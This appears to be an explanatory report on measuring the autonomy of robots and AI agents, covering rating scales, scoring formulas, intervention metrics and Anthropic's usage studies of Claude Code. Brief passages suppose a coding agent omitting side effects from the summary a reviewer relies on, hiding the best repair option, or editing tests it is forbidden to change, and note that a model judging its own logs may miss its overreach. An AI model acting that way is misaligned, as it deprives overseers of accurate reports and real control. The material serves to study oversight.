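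- Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its surroundings. It combines how much the agent can change with where it acts: in a simulation, in the real world through some intermediary, or physically.
- Goal complexity runs from GC.0, no goal, to GC.5, where the agent can generate its own structure of goals and interpret vague instructions.
- Generality runs from G.0, no area of use, to G.5, the full range of human cognitive tasks.

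The researchers profiled four systems, three of them well behind the current state of AI. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has moderate autonomy but affects nothing outside its game. ChatGPT-3.5 is much more general but acts only when a user asks it to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools scores higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity than a chatbot that can only answer. A Waymo driverless car, at autonomy level A.4, has little generality but acts directly on the physical world. The four systems can't be ranked on a single scale from "less of an agent" to "more of an agent", because AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less generality.

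A profile can also show a change that an autonomy scale would not. If the company gave the coding agent access to its bank account but kept every approval step, the agent's efficacy would rise while its autonomy stayed the same. 凤凰网 similarly says that a financial agent that recommends trades should not face the same rules as one that can move millions of dollars itself. The profiles are still a conceptual proposal, with no numerical measures for the four properties, and nobody has settled who should decide where one level ends and the next begins.

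### Rating the coding agent

A rating should begin with a list of the agent's tasks. For the coding agent, suppose the developer can read its log and cancel the job, but cannot otherwise steer it while it works. The agent has to ask her for the password to a test database. A reviewer accepts or rejects the finished repair, and staff, rather than the agent, release new versions to customers. The ratings in the table are based on what the company permits the agent to do.

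| Task | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Find the code that causes the bug | 8, the log shows what it read if anyone looks | 5, observer |
| Choose a repair | 7, it explains its choice in the proposal | 5, observer |
| Edit files in its own copy | 7, the proposal shows every changed line | 5, observer |
| Run the tests | 7, the proposal includes the results | 4, approver, because of the password |
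| Merge the repair into the main code | 5, it needs the reviewer's approval | 4, approver |
| Release the new version to customers | 1, people do it without the agent | Not on the scale, because the agent has no part in it |

The two scales agree fairly well on the merge and less well elsewhere. Feng and colleagues' scale rates finding the code and choosing a repair the same, because the developer's role is the same in both. Sheridan and Verplank's scale separates them by how the developer learns what happened. Only Feng and colleagues' scale captures the request for a password. The agent as a whole is at their level 4, the second highest, which may surprise a company that considers its approval step tight control. If the reviewer could also send comments for the agent to incorporate into a new version, the merge would be closer to level 3.

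The average of the six ratings in the middle column is 35 ÷ 6, or about 5.8. Suppose the company drops the review, so that the agent merges its own repairs and reports them afterwards. The merge moves from level 5 to level 7, and the average rises to 37 ÷ 6, or about 6.2. Suppose instead that the company keeps the review but the agent stops logging which files it reads. Finding the code moves from level 8 to level 10, and the average again rises to about 6.2. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a change that lets a faulty repair enter the product without anyone having looked at it from one that removes a record the developer seldom opened.

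Averaging autonomy levels over individual actions can hide the loss of a safeguard. Raters may do this because logs list actions one by one. If a job takes 200 actions and only one is a merge, removing the review before that merge raises the average by only 0.01. Reporting the riskiest action separately avoids this problem, as in "merges only with a reviewer's approval; works alone until then".

The rating also depends on how finely the rater divides the tasks. The task "edit files" covers both the product's code and the tests that check it, but the company forbids the agent to change the tests. This ban is only an instruction, so for test files the agent is at level 1 by permission but could act at level 7. Some schemes, including the one ExxonMobil's team uses, rate capability and permission separately to show such gaps.

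The four-function model also reveals a weakness in the merge. The reviewer makes the decision, but the agent gathered and analysed the information and wrote the summary that the reviewer reads. If the summary leaves out an unwanted side effect and the reviewer doesn't check the code, the approval adds little protection. The merge is rated "Level 5" however carefully the reviewer checks it.

### The case against levels

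*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended abandoning autonomy levels. The board's task force reviewed many of the studies of these levels that the Pentagon had funded and found them "not particularly helpful" for designing machines. It had watched the armed services, and even groups within one service, spend a great deal of time and money on competing definitions.

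The task force objected that a machine has no single level. A drone may hold its course by itself while an operator points its camera and a commander chooses what to look at, so it is at several levels at once, and the division of work changes when it lands. The task force also thought that levels focus attention on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and people work together. It was especially critical of plans that expected each new model to reach a higher level. It thought these plans produced brittle machines, which worked in the conditions their designers expected but needed extra staff in all others.

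The Defense Science Board instead wanted designers to ask which decisions the machine and the people make at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how this division changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. It also wanted them to state what each piece of automation makes worse. For example, a route planner that finds the shortest path across the company site may work poorly when a film crew lays cables over that path. The task force called this a trade-off between optimal performance and resilience, and listed four others, including one between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer applies.

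The objection that a system can operate at several levels at once is sound, but a table of tasks like the one for the coding agent largely answers it. The claim that levels caused brittle designs is less well supported. The same report says that, because of the wars of the time, the forces fielded unmanned systems before they had refined their procedures or trained properly with them. That could have caused much of the same trouble whatever scheme was used.

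Johnson and colleagues, mainly at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, object to the ordering of the levels. If a computer filters the options and the human has no other way to find out what they are, the computer may hold most of the power, even though offering options seems a more modest role than choosing among them. A coding agent that presents two repairs and leaves out the best one has largely made the decision, although it rates only a 3 on the scale.

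They also argue that a rating depends on how narrowly the rater defines the task. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. In the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars organised by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, some entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Such a car is fully autonomous if the task is to follow an empty road, but semi-autonomous if the task is to drive through a town.

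Their main complaint is that levels measure independence, when a team needs interdependence, the ways its members rely on one another. Some of this reliance is hard, meaning the work cannot continue without it. For example, the coding agent cannot merge until the reviewer approves. The rest is soft, meaning the work could continue without it but goes better with it. The agent might warn that a repair is taking longer than expected or mention that a nearby function has a similar bug, and the developer might tell it which parts of the code customers complain about most. No level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale requires any of this, apart from the reports after an action.

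Johnson and colleagues therefore want designers to list what the person and the agent each do, what each needs from the other, and how a change would affect those needs. Suppose the developer asks the agent for several possible repairs and picks one, and the company decides to let the agent pick by itself. A level scale would record this as an increase in autonomy. Their list would show that the developer can no longer direct the choice or see the alternatives, so she is less likely to notice when the agent chooses badly. This is much more useful to a designer than a number. But they argue from worked examples and report no experiment in which teams using such lists built better systems than teams using levels.

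### Why regulators keep them

Critics of levels mostly focus on the needs of designers, which differ from those of people who write rules. A law that treats two kinds of vehicle differently must define the boundary between them in words that manufacturers, police and insurers interpret the same way. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation used J3016's six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, which helped to make them the de facto global standard. In aviation, FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table of automation levels from high to low.

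In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, compared the document to a constitution. It stays general, and other standards supply the detail on matters such as testing and vehicle manoeuvres. For the 2021 edition, SAE International worked with the international standards body ISO in a group with members from nine countries, so that the terms would have the same meaning across borders. Wide adoption makes the levels hard to replace, whether or not they are well chosen.

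Users need common terms too. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what AI agents could do and what their own role was. Some misjudged when they had to take over. Others hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go in carrying them out. A label such as "this agent will ask you before it buys anything" would have helped them, but a list of interdependencies written for engineers probably would not.

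J3016 has an advantage over scales for AI agents because it covers a single, familiar task, driving, and the most important question is who has to watch the road. An AI agent may do tasks as different as repairing code and booking flights. To set clearer boundaries for agents, Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate". A government agency, non-profit organisation or company would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would have to submit evidence that the agent stays within that level, and renew the certificate after a change, such as adding a tool that can alter a database.

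They also warn against using levels to measure danger. For example, a safety rule might permit an agent that needs a human to earn money and restrict one that doesn't. If the permitted agent needs only a user's click on "approve", the two are about equally risky. A certificate for the coding agent would also have to specify the review before each merge, because "Level 4" alone could equally describe an agent that asks for a database password and then sends its repairs straight to customers.

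## Scoring the autonomy of a robot

An autonomy level cannot distinguish between two robots on the same step of the scale. Suppose the site manager is choosing between two delivery carts that both drive themselves and stop safely when something fails. One needs the remote operator once a day and the other once an hour, but only the second can drive on ice. Since the early 1990s, engineers have proposed numerical scores to reflect such differences. Most of these scores combine several measurements into one number, and the method of combining them can determine which cart scores higher.

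### Three axes and a weighted average

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought military and civilian agencies together to agree on how to describe the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents what the group developed in 17 workshops. According to NIST, the group became a committee of SAE, the society that defined the levels of driving automation, in January 2008.

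ALFUS rates a robot on three axes, only one of which is independence from people, because a machine can run without help, as a washing machine does, and still not be considered highly autonomous.

- Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks, the coordination with other machines, the planning that the robot must do on the spot, and how well it must understand its situation.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and how quickly all of these change. One proposed measure divides the number of choices open to the robot by the number that would achieve its task. If a cart reaches a junction with four exits and only one leads to its destination, the result is 4. If all four do, it is 1, and if none does, it is infinite.
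- Human independence covers the share of mission time that people spend interacting with the robot, the share of the plan that they prepare beforehand, their workload, and whether they give it whole missions or individual steering commands.

To score a robot, the rater breaks its mission into smaller and smaller tasks and marks each of the smallest on every relevant metric. The rater then averages the marks upwards until the whole mission has one score per axis. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a mission to scout a route. One small task in it gets a 6 on one complexity metric and an 8 on another, which has a slightly higher weight:

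$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 8 \times 1.2}{2} = 7.8$$

This calculation divides by the number of metrics. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, would give 7.1. Under the first method, a task that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11 overall, although the scale ends at 10. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. They wanted raters to use only the weights 0 and 1 until guidelines were written, but their own example uses other weights.

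An average can also hide a weakness that makes the robot useless. If a robot scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactical behaviour, its average is 5, but it cannot carry out clever tactics if it cannot tell what is going on around it. In such cases Huang and colleagues recommend taking the lower score.

They thought a single index for all three axes was too simple. Scores of 5 for mission, 5 for environment and 5 for independence add up to 15. So do scores of 2, 5 and 8, which describe a robot that does simple work almost unaided, and 7, 2 and 6, which describe one that does difficult work in easy surroundings.

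ALFUS works better as a checklist than as a measuring instrument. According to RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels*, it provides no standard way to break down a mission, test every task, handle overlapping metrics, set the scoring scales, or merge the results into a final level. Two manufacturers could follow the framework faithfully and give the same cart different scores. Even the difficulty of the surroundings depends partly on the robot. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that stops a small one, but the small one can use a bridge too narrow for the large one.

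### Scores that leave out the mission

ALFUS is a contextual measure, so a robot's score depends on the mission and the place. This is a drawback for a buyer who has to choose a robot before knowing where it will work. Durst, Gray and Trentini proposed a score for ground vehicles that leaves out both mission and surroundings in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011), and extended it to other uncrewed vehicles in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (2013). To calculate this score, called non-contextual autonomy potential (NCAP), engineers test the vehicle's components and use the results to predict how independently it could operate.

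Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, applied NCAP to seven small drones, which they labelled A to G. The first part of the score is a level from 0 to 3:

- At level 0 the drone has sensors but builds no model of its surroundings, and a person flies it.
- At level 1 it builds a model, for example by detecting an object in its camera picture, but a person still steers.
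- At level 2 it also plans, for example by proposing several paths from which a person picks one.
- At level 3 it carries out its plan without human help.

RoboticLab points out that a drone that acts without help gets the same level whether it succeeds or fails completely at its mission. The second part of the score is meant to capture quality by combining ten features of the drone, including flight time, charging time, camera resolution, range, weight, top speed, number of sensors and number of pre-programmed behaviours.

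Minutes and metres per second do not add up to anything, so an engineer first has to convert every feature to a common scale. One way is to divide each value by the highest in the group. Another is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value lies above or below the group's average. With all ten features weighted equally, Hertel and colleagues obtained these rankings:

| Drone | Autonomy level | Component rank, dividing by the maximum | Component rank, z-score |
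|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6th | 7th |
| B | 1 | 7th | 2nd |
| C | 0 | 5th | 5th |
| D | 3 | 4th | 4th |
| E | 3 | 1st | 1st |
| F | 0 | 2nd | 3rd |
| G | 0 | 3rd | 6th |

Drone B rises from last place to second, although the drone hasn't changed. Drone E came first under all five methods that Hertel and colleagues tried, so a buyer can trust that result. The researchers prefer to raise each feature to the power of its weight and multiply the results, because the ranking then doesn't depend on the units used to measure the features.

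The original NCAP added the level to the component score. When the component scores come from dividing by the maximum, drone B totals 1 + 0.17 = 1.17 and drone F, which a person flies, totals 0 + 0.39 = 0.39. Multiplying the features instead produces larger component scores, which puts F ahead despite its lack of autonomy, with 0 + 3.81 = 3.81 to B's 1 + 2.29 = 3.29.

Hertel and colleagues therefore reject addition. They plot the level along one axis and the component score along the other, and use the distance from zero as the overall score. The distance has much the same weakness. Drone A, which avoids obstacles and lands by itself, has a level of 3 and a component score of 2.48, which gives

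$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2.48^2} \approx 3.89$$

This is barely above the piloted drone F's 3.81. If the range were in kilometres instead of metres, every component score would halve, and the two distances would be about 3.2 and 1.9. The plot is useful because it shows the two parts separately, and a report on the drones should too.

The features are also questionable as measures of autonomy. A person has to fly a light drone with a sharp camera just as much as a heavy one with a poor camera, even though the light one may be a better purchase.

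*A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* again takes the mission into account. Its "mission performance potential" predicts how well a vehicle will perform a given set of missions at a given autonomy level. The method allows for a vehicle performing worse at a higher level, a possibility that neither ALFUS nor NCAP quantifies. The paper compares its prediction for a target-tracking drone with the results of a field test. One vehicle on one kind of mission is thin evidence, but comparing predictions with field results is the right way to check a predictive score.

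### Goals multiplied by uncertainties

Antsaklis, who defines autonomy as achieving goals under uncertainty without outside help, turns his definition directly into a formula:

$$L = M_G \times M_U$$

*L* is the level of autonomy, $M_G$ measures the set of goals that the machine achieves, and $M_U$ measures the set of uncertainties under which it achieves them. The simplest way to measure both is to count. Suppose the site manager lists five goals, such as delivering parcels and returning to the charger, and ten disturbances, such as rain, crowds and ice. Robot A meets four of the goals under three of the disturbances, while robot B meets two of the goals under eight:

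$$L_A = \tfrac{4}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{10} = 0.24, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{2}{5} \times \tfrac{8}{10} = 0.32$$

Robot B looks more autonomous. But perhaps only five of the ten disturbances ever occur on this site, and A can handle three of them and B four:

$$L_A = \tfrac{4}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{5} = 0.48, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{2}{5} \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.32$$

Now A is ahead. Most of B's advantage came from conditions it would never meet on this site, such as deep snow. A manufacturer could inflate its robot's score by padding the list with disturbances the robot handles well, so the buyer should write the list.

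Counting also treats all goals as equal. If B's two goals don't include delivering parcels, its score of 0.32 is no use to the manager. Antsaklis says the measure of goals should reflect their importance and complexity as well as their number, and the measure of uncertainties should reflect their size and frequency. He doesn't say how to set these weights, though the score depends heavily on them.

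His own example illustrates the problem. A second version of the formula divides by the outside intervention that the machine needs, $M_I$, which he assumes to be the inverse of $M_U$:

$$L = \frac{M_G}{M_I}$$

Antsaklis applies both versions to SAE's six driving levels. He gives every level the same goal, driving as well as a human under any normal road conditions, and sets $M_G$ at 10. He assigns values to the uncertainties, from 0.1 at level 0 to 10 at level 5. In an alternative calibration, he assigns the interventions at levels 1 to 4 evenly spaced values of 8, 6, 4 and 2.

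| SAE level | Score with evenly spaced uncertainties | Score with evenly spaced interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

A level 4 car has 80% of the autonomy of a level 5 car in one column and 5% in the other. Both columns put the levels in the same order, but neither set of numbers came from measuring cars, so a reader should rely only on the order.

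The formula is most useful for comparing robots on one agreed list of goals and disturbances. Unless one robot can do everything the other can and more, the manager should look at the list before the score.

### Precision and speed against a requirement

Gyagenda and Roth measure how well a robot performs each capability that its task requires. They derived their metrics from an old method for evaluating human jobs, which gives skills half the weight and divides the rest among responsibility, effort and working conditions. The corresponding factors for a robot are capability, reliability, responsiveness and the complexity of its environment. They don't score complexity separately, because it determines how reliable and responsive the robot must be.

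The rater first lists the capabilities that the task cannot do without. For driving, Gyagenda and Roth list seven, including control of heading, detection of objects and planning of the local path. Each capability then gets two ratios:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{required}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{actual}}}, \qquad \text{responsiveness} = \frac{t_{\text{required}}}{t_{\text{actual}}}$$

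Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors, a measure of how widely they scatter, and *t* is the response time. A ratio of 1 means the robot just meets the requirement. Any ratio below 1 counts as zero.

In their driving example, a car on a motorway must keep its heading within 1.5° and update its control 150 times a second. Car A keeps within 1.0° and updates 200 times a second. Its reliability for heading is (1.5 ÷ 1.0)² = 2.25 and its responsiveness is 200 ÷ 150 = 1.33, so the product of the two is 3. The "degree of autonomy" combines these products for all *n* capabilities:

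$$\text{degree} = \frac{n^2}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\text{reliability}_i \times \text{responsiveness}_i}}$$

The formula limits how far one excellent capability can make up for mediocre ones. If a robot needs two capabilities and just meets the requirement for both, its degree is 4 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. If it becomes a hundred times better at one, its degree rises only to 4 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 3.96.

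A separate level from 0 to 4 records where the robot meets the requirements. Level 4 means it meets them everywhere it is supposed to work. At levels 1 to 3, its reliability, its responsiveness or both are good enough only in some areas. Level 0 covers every robot that people control or supervise, so the scheme cannot be used to compare supervised robots.

Gyagenda and Roth tried their formulas on two invented cars in a world of motorways and built-up areas. Car A scores 27.52 on motorways and car B scores 23.47. But car B is at level 4 because it also meets the stricter requirements for built-up areas, where it scores 19.23. Car A, at level 2, steers too imprecisely for built-up areas and misses the 0.29-metre limit on sideways position by one centimetre. A buyer who compared only the motorway scores might wrongly choose car A for driving in town.

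Their other demonstration applies the framework to the rules of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, in which robots had to explore unfamiliar underground spaces and report the position of hidden objects to within five metres. The final lasted 60 minutes. Gyagenda and Roth worked out what the rules implied for each capability, such as a new map about every ten seconds, and found that the organisers had left most requirements to the teams. They also noticed that the contest for physical robots depended on one final run, while the contest for simulated robots averaged several runs in several scenarios. Reliability, as they define it, measures how much a robot's performance varies, which a single run cannot show.

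The metrics are useful because an engineer can measure them, even while the robot is working. A monitor can compare the current error bounds with the limits and raise an alarm when a capability falls below its requirement. But the formulas assume that capabilities do not affect one another, that errors follow a bell curve and that the robot is always available. Gyagenda and Roth concede that some applications will not fit these assumptions. Scores for different tasks are also not comparable, because the lowest passing score equals the number of capabilities. A car that barely passes on seven capabilities gets a 7, while a lawnmower that barely passes on four gets a 4.

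More fundamentally, Gyagenda and Roth's objection to purely external measures also applies to their own metrics, since error variance and response time don't show whether a machine chooses anything. For example, a tram would score very well on sideways position even though the rails steer it.

### Judging an unfamiliar robot by its behaviour

These methods all require the robot's specifications, a list of its goals, or access for testing. Someone who sees an unknown drone overhead has none of these. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes a score that relies only on what an observer can see.

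The observer needs a table of human actions for the same kind of vehicle, such as a left turn with a certain speed, angle and duration. Software records the robot's actions as a sequence of symbols and compares it with the human sequence. The score is the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, if a human driver would go forward, turn left, go forward and stop, and the robot also stops before the turn, the distance is 1. Pittman maps scores to five levels, with scores under 2 at level 1 and scores from 5 to 5.9 at level 5. These are minimum levels, because a robot may be capable of more than it shows.

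The measure's main flaw is that it gives a robot a higher level of autonomy when its behaviour is further from a human's. A self-driving car that has learned to drive exactly like a careful human would get the lowest level. One with a faulty steering motor would get a high level, and so would a remote-controlled car with a clumsy operator. The number of edits also tends to grow with the length of the recording, and the formula does not correct for this.

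Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical proposal and reports no tests. He acknowledges that it depends on good sensors, that an adversary could feed it misleading behaviour, and that it cannot handle actions with no human equivalent. Such a measure is needed, especially in defence, but no evidence yet connects the score to how independently a robot is acting.

### Measuring the human's share of the work

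A robot's independence can also be measured by how much work it leaves to people. One of the oldest metrics, which Gyagenda and Roth trace to a 1991 conference paper, counts the commands a robot receives and the data it sends back for someone else to interpret. A robot is rated more autonomous when it needs fewer commands and sends back less data. Gyagenda and Roth object that commands differ in importance. "Go to building C" and "turn five degrees left" each count as one command, but the first leaves the robot to work out the whole route.

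Time is a better unit than commands. Neglect tolerance is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable standard. Huang and colleagues mention it as a possible way to measure human intervention time. Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can run at once. If each robot can do without attention for a certain neglect time, and then needs a certain interaction time, the highest possible fan-out is

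$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Suppose a delivery cart can run for 12 minutes and then needs the operator for 3. The fan-out is 15 ÷ 3 = 5, because the operator can help four other carts while the first is running. In practice it will be lower. If the operator needs another minute to work out what each cart is doing, every cart takes up 4 minutes in every 15, and one person can manage only three. The formula also assumes that the carts take turns, but if two get stuck at the same moment, one has to wait.

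The same arithmetic gives practical meaning to ALFUS's scale for human independence, which assigns bands of interaction time to some levels. The values in the last column of the table are calculated from the formula and rounded down to whole robots.

| Share of mission time with human interaction | ALFUS level of human independence | Most robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching zero | 10 | No fixed limit |
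| 6% to 35% | 7 | 16 to 2 |
| 36% to 65% | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| 66% to 95% | 1 | 1 |

A company that hopes to save on operators gains almost nothing by moving a robot from level 1 to level 4, but differences between robots around level 7 matter a great deal. One person could in theory run sixteen carts if each needs an operator 6% of the time, but only two if each needs one 35% of the time.

Interaction time omits some of the work people do. Someone may spend two hours planning a mission that then runs for one hour without help, so ALFUS counts planning separately. Interaction time also does not measure how hard the operator is working. Huang and colleagues considered several indicators of workload, including the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks and the share of time the operator can look away, but did not settle on one.

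Intervention rates are simpler still. They measure how often people step in per hour or per mile, or the average time or distance between interventions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted such a rate for driverless cars, based on "disengagements", which occur when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. The choice of unit can change the result. Two carts that each need six interventions in 60 km have the same rate per kilometre. But if the first takes 10 hours and the second 20, the first has 0.6 interventions per hour and the second 0.3, so the second scores better only because it is slower.

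Pittman describes another variant, from a 2021 paper by Meakin. It subtracts the number of supervisor interactions from the number of changes in the environment and divides the result by the number of changes. With 10 interactions and 200 changes, the fraction is 190 ÷ 200 = 0.95. If the log also records every step a pedestrian takes, there may be 2,000 changes, and the fraction rises to 0.995 even though the robot has not improved.

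Gyagenda and Roth consider disengagement rates a bad measure because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. A company can lower its rate by testing on easy routes, at quiet times of day or in good weather. The rate also doesn't measure how difficult the surroundings were or how well the car drove.

A company can improve the figure in other ways without improving the robot. It can log three corrections in a row as one intervention, or reclassify a rescue as scheduled maintenance. It can also raise fan-out by lowering the acceptable standard. For example, a cart that is allowed to stand in front of a blocked door for half an hour has a long neglect time, although it is delivering nothing. The most dangerous method is to discourage operators from intervening, because this improves the rate but makes the cart more likely to hit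 someone.

Even an accurately reported intervention rate can mislead when the test is short. If a cart covers 300 km without an intervention, its true rate could still be as high as one per 100 km. At that rate, it would complete 300 km without an intervention about one time in twenty. To support a claim of no more than one per 1,000 km with the same confidence, the cart would need to cover about 3,000 km without an intervention, under the conditions to which the claim applies.

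### Choosing a metric

A single metric is unlikely to suit every purpose. Gyagenda and Roth cite a 2014 study in which researchers used ten frameworks, including ALFUS, to classify six uncrewed aircraft. Only four frameworks could classify all six, and only one did so unambiguously. That framework did not distinguish an aircraft that could work unsupervised from one that needed supervision or from one that a person flew by remote control.

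A site manager who has to compare two carts could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the score. If the question is how many operators to hire, measure neglect time and interaction time. If it is whether a cart can work in a certain place, measure its performance there. A score for "autonomy in general" answers neither question.
2. Decide whether the place of work is known. If it is, list the goals and the disturbances that occur there and record which goals each cart meets under which disturbances. If it isn't, use a non-contextual level to narrow the choice, and test the remaining carts once the place is known.
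3. Set the minimum requirements before the tests begin. Gyagenda and Roth's ratios are suitable where precision and response time matter. Leave out any cart that fails an essential requirement, however well it does on the others.
4. Define an intervention in writing, including whether a bystander's press of the red button counts and when two corrections count as one. Have someone other than the manufacturer choose the routes, times and weather. Report the distance, the hours and the number of interventions along with the rate.
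5. Calculate any combined score again with different weights and a different common scale. If the order of the carts changes, give the separate measurements to the people who will decide and let them state which matters most.
6. Report at least one result that would get worse if someone manipulated the main metric. For an intervention rate, this could be the number of collisions and near misses, and for fan-out the number of parcels delivered per cart per day.

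## Measuring how independently AI agents work

Most robot metrics, such as kilometres driven and steering error, don't apply to a coding agent. Evaluators can instead record how people use the agent, test what it accomplishes without help, or read the software that determines when it must stop and ask. These methods measure different things, so the same agent can look closely supervised under one method and highly independent under another.

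### Recording how people use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of data about its Claude AI models. The first is sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic can follow these sessions from start to finish, but they cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. These calls come from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build Claude into their own products. The sample spans thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link one call to the next, so it couldn't reconstruct whole jobs.

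Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks, or because people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

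The increase was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that users were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. That is plausible, but duration is a crude measure of independence because it also depends on how fast the model generates output. One Anthropic model has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 40-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, fast mode would cut it to 16 minutes without changing how independent the agent was.

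Claude Code asks for approval before every action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Both can rise together because approving and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise. Suppose the agent is about to edit the wrong file. A beginner who checks every action refuses the edit when the agent asks for approval. An experienced user sees the edit happening and stops the agent. Both have intervened, but only the experienced user adds to the interruption rate. Treating that rate as a measure of dependence would make the beginners' agents look more autonomous, even though the beginners were checking almost everything.

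Experience may not fully explain the approval figures, because heavy users may have been readier to delegate from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions were not responses to a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 14%, they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude Code also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest,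 and more often than users interrupted it. A count of interruptions leaves out these questions, in which the agent handed decisions back to a person.

Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success makes the drop in interventions more informative, because interventions can also fall when people stop paying attention.

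In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%), probably in part because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

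The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions is per action, so the risk over a whole job can be much higher. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 200 tool calls would contain 1.6 of them on average. The sample also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps. A coding agent that makes 200 calls to fix a bug counts fifty times as much as a booking agent that makes four.

### Claude as the judge of its own traffic

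Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons, so they had Claude read each tool call in its context and judge how complex the task was, whether a person was involved and what safeguards existed. Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are useful for comparing kinds of action but mean little individually.

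Where Anthropic could check the judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when the agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in the calls. Some customers may also have people check the results later, which Anthropic cannot observe. Claude also couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and it doesn't know whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades.

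Claude may also have the same blind spots as a judge that it has as an agent. If it fails to notice that it has gone beyond its instructions, it may miss this again when it reads the record. Another company's model, or human readers working with customers who consent, would provide a more independent check.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures something closer to self-direction. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions are about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

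On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt, and occasionally more than 100. It took about 8 when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself. The number of actions is therefore related to who decides, but only loosely, because even the users who kept the most control let Claude take several actions at a time.

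Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices' prompts led to about 5 actions each and experts' to about 12, or 2.4 times as many. This gap was much smaller after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up the five-point expertise scale was then associated with 9% more actions, so the four steps from novice to expert correspond to about 41% more (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41). Part of the remaining gap may result from how expertise was measured, because Claude judged it partly by how precisely people framed their directions, and precise directions make it easier for Claude to work longer without asking questions.

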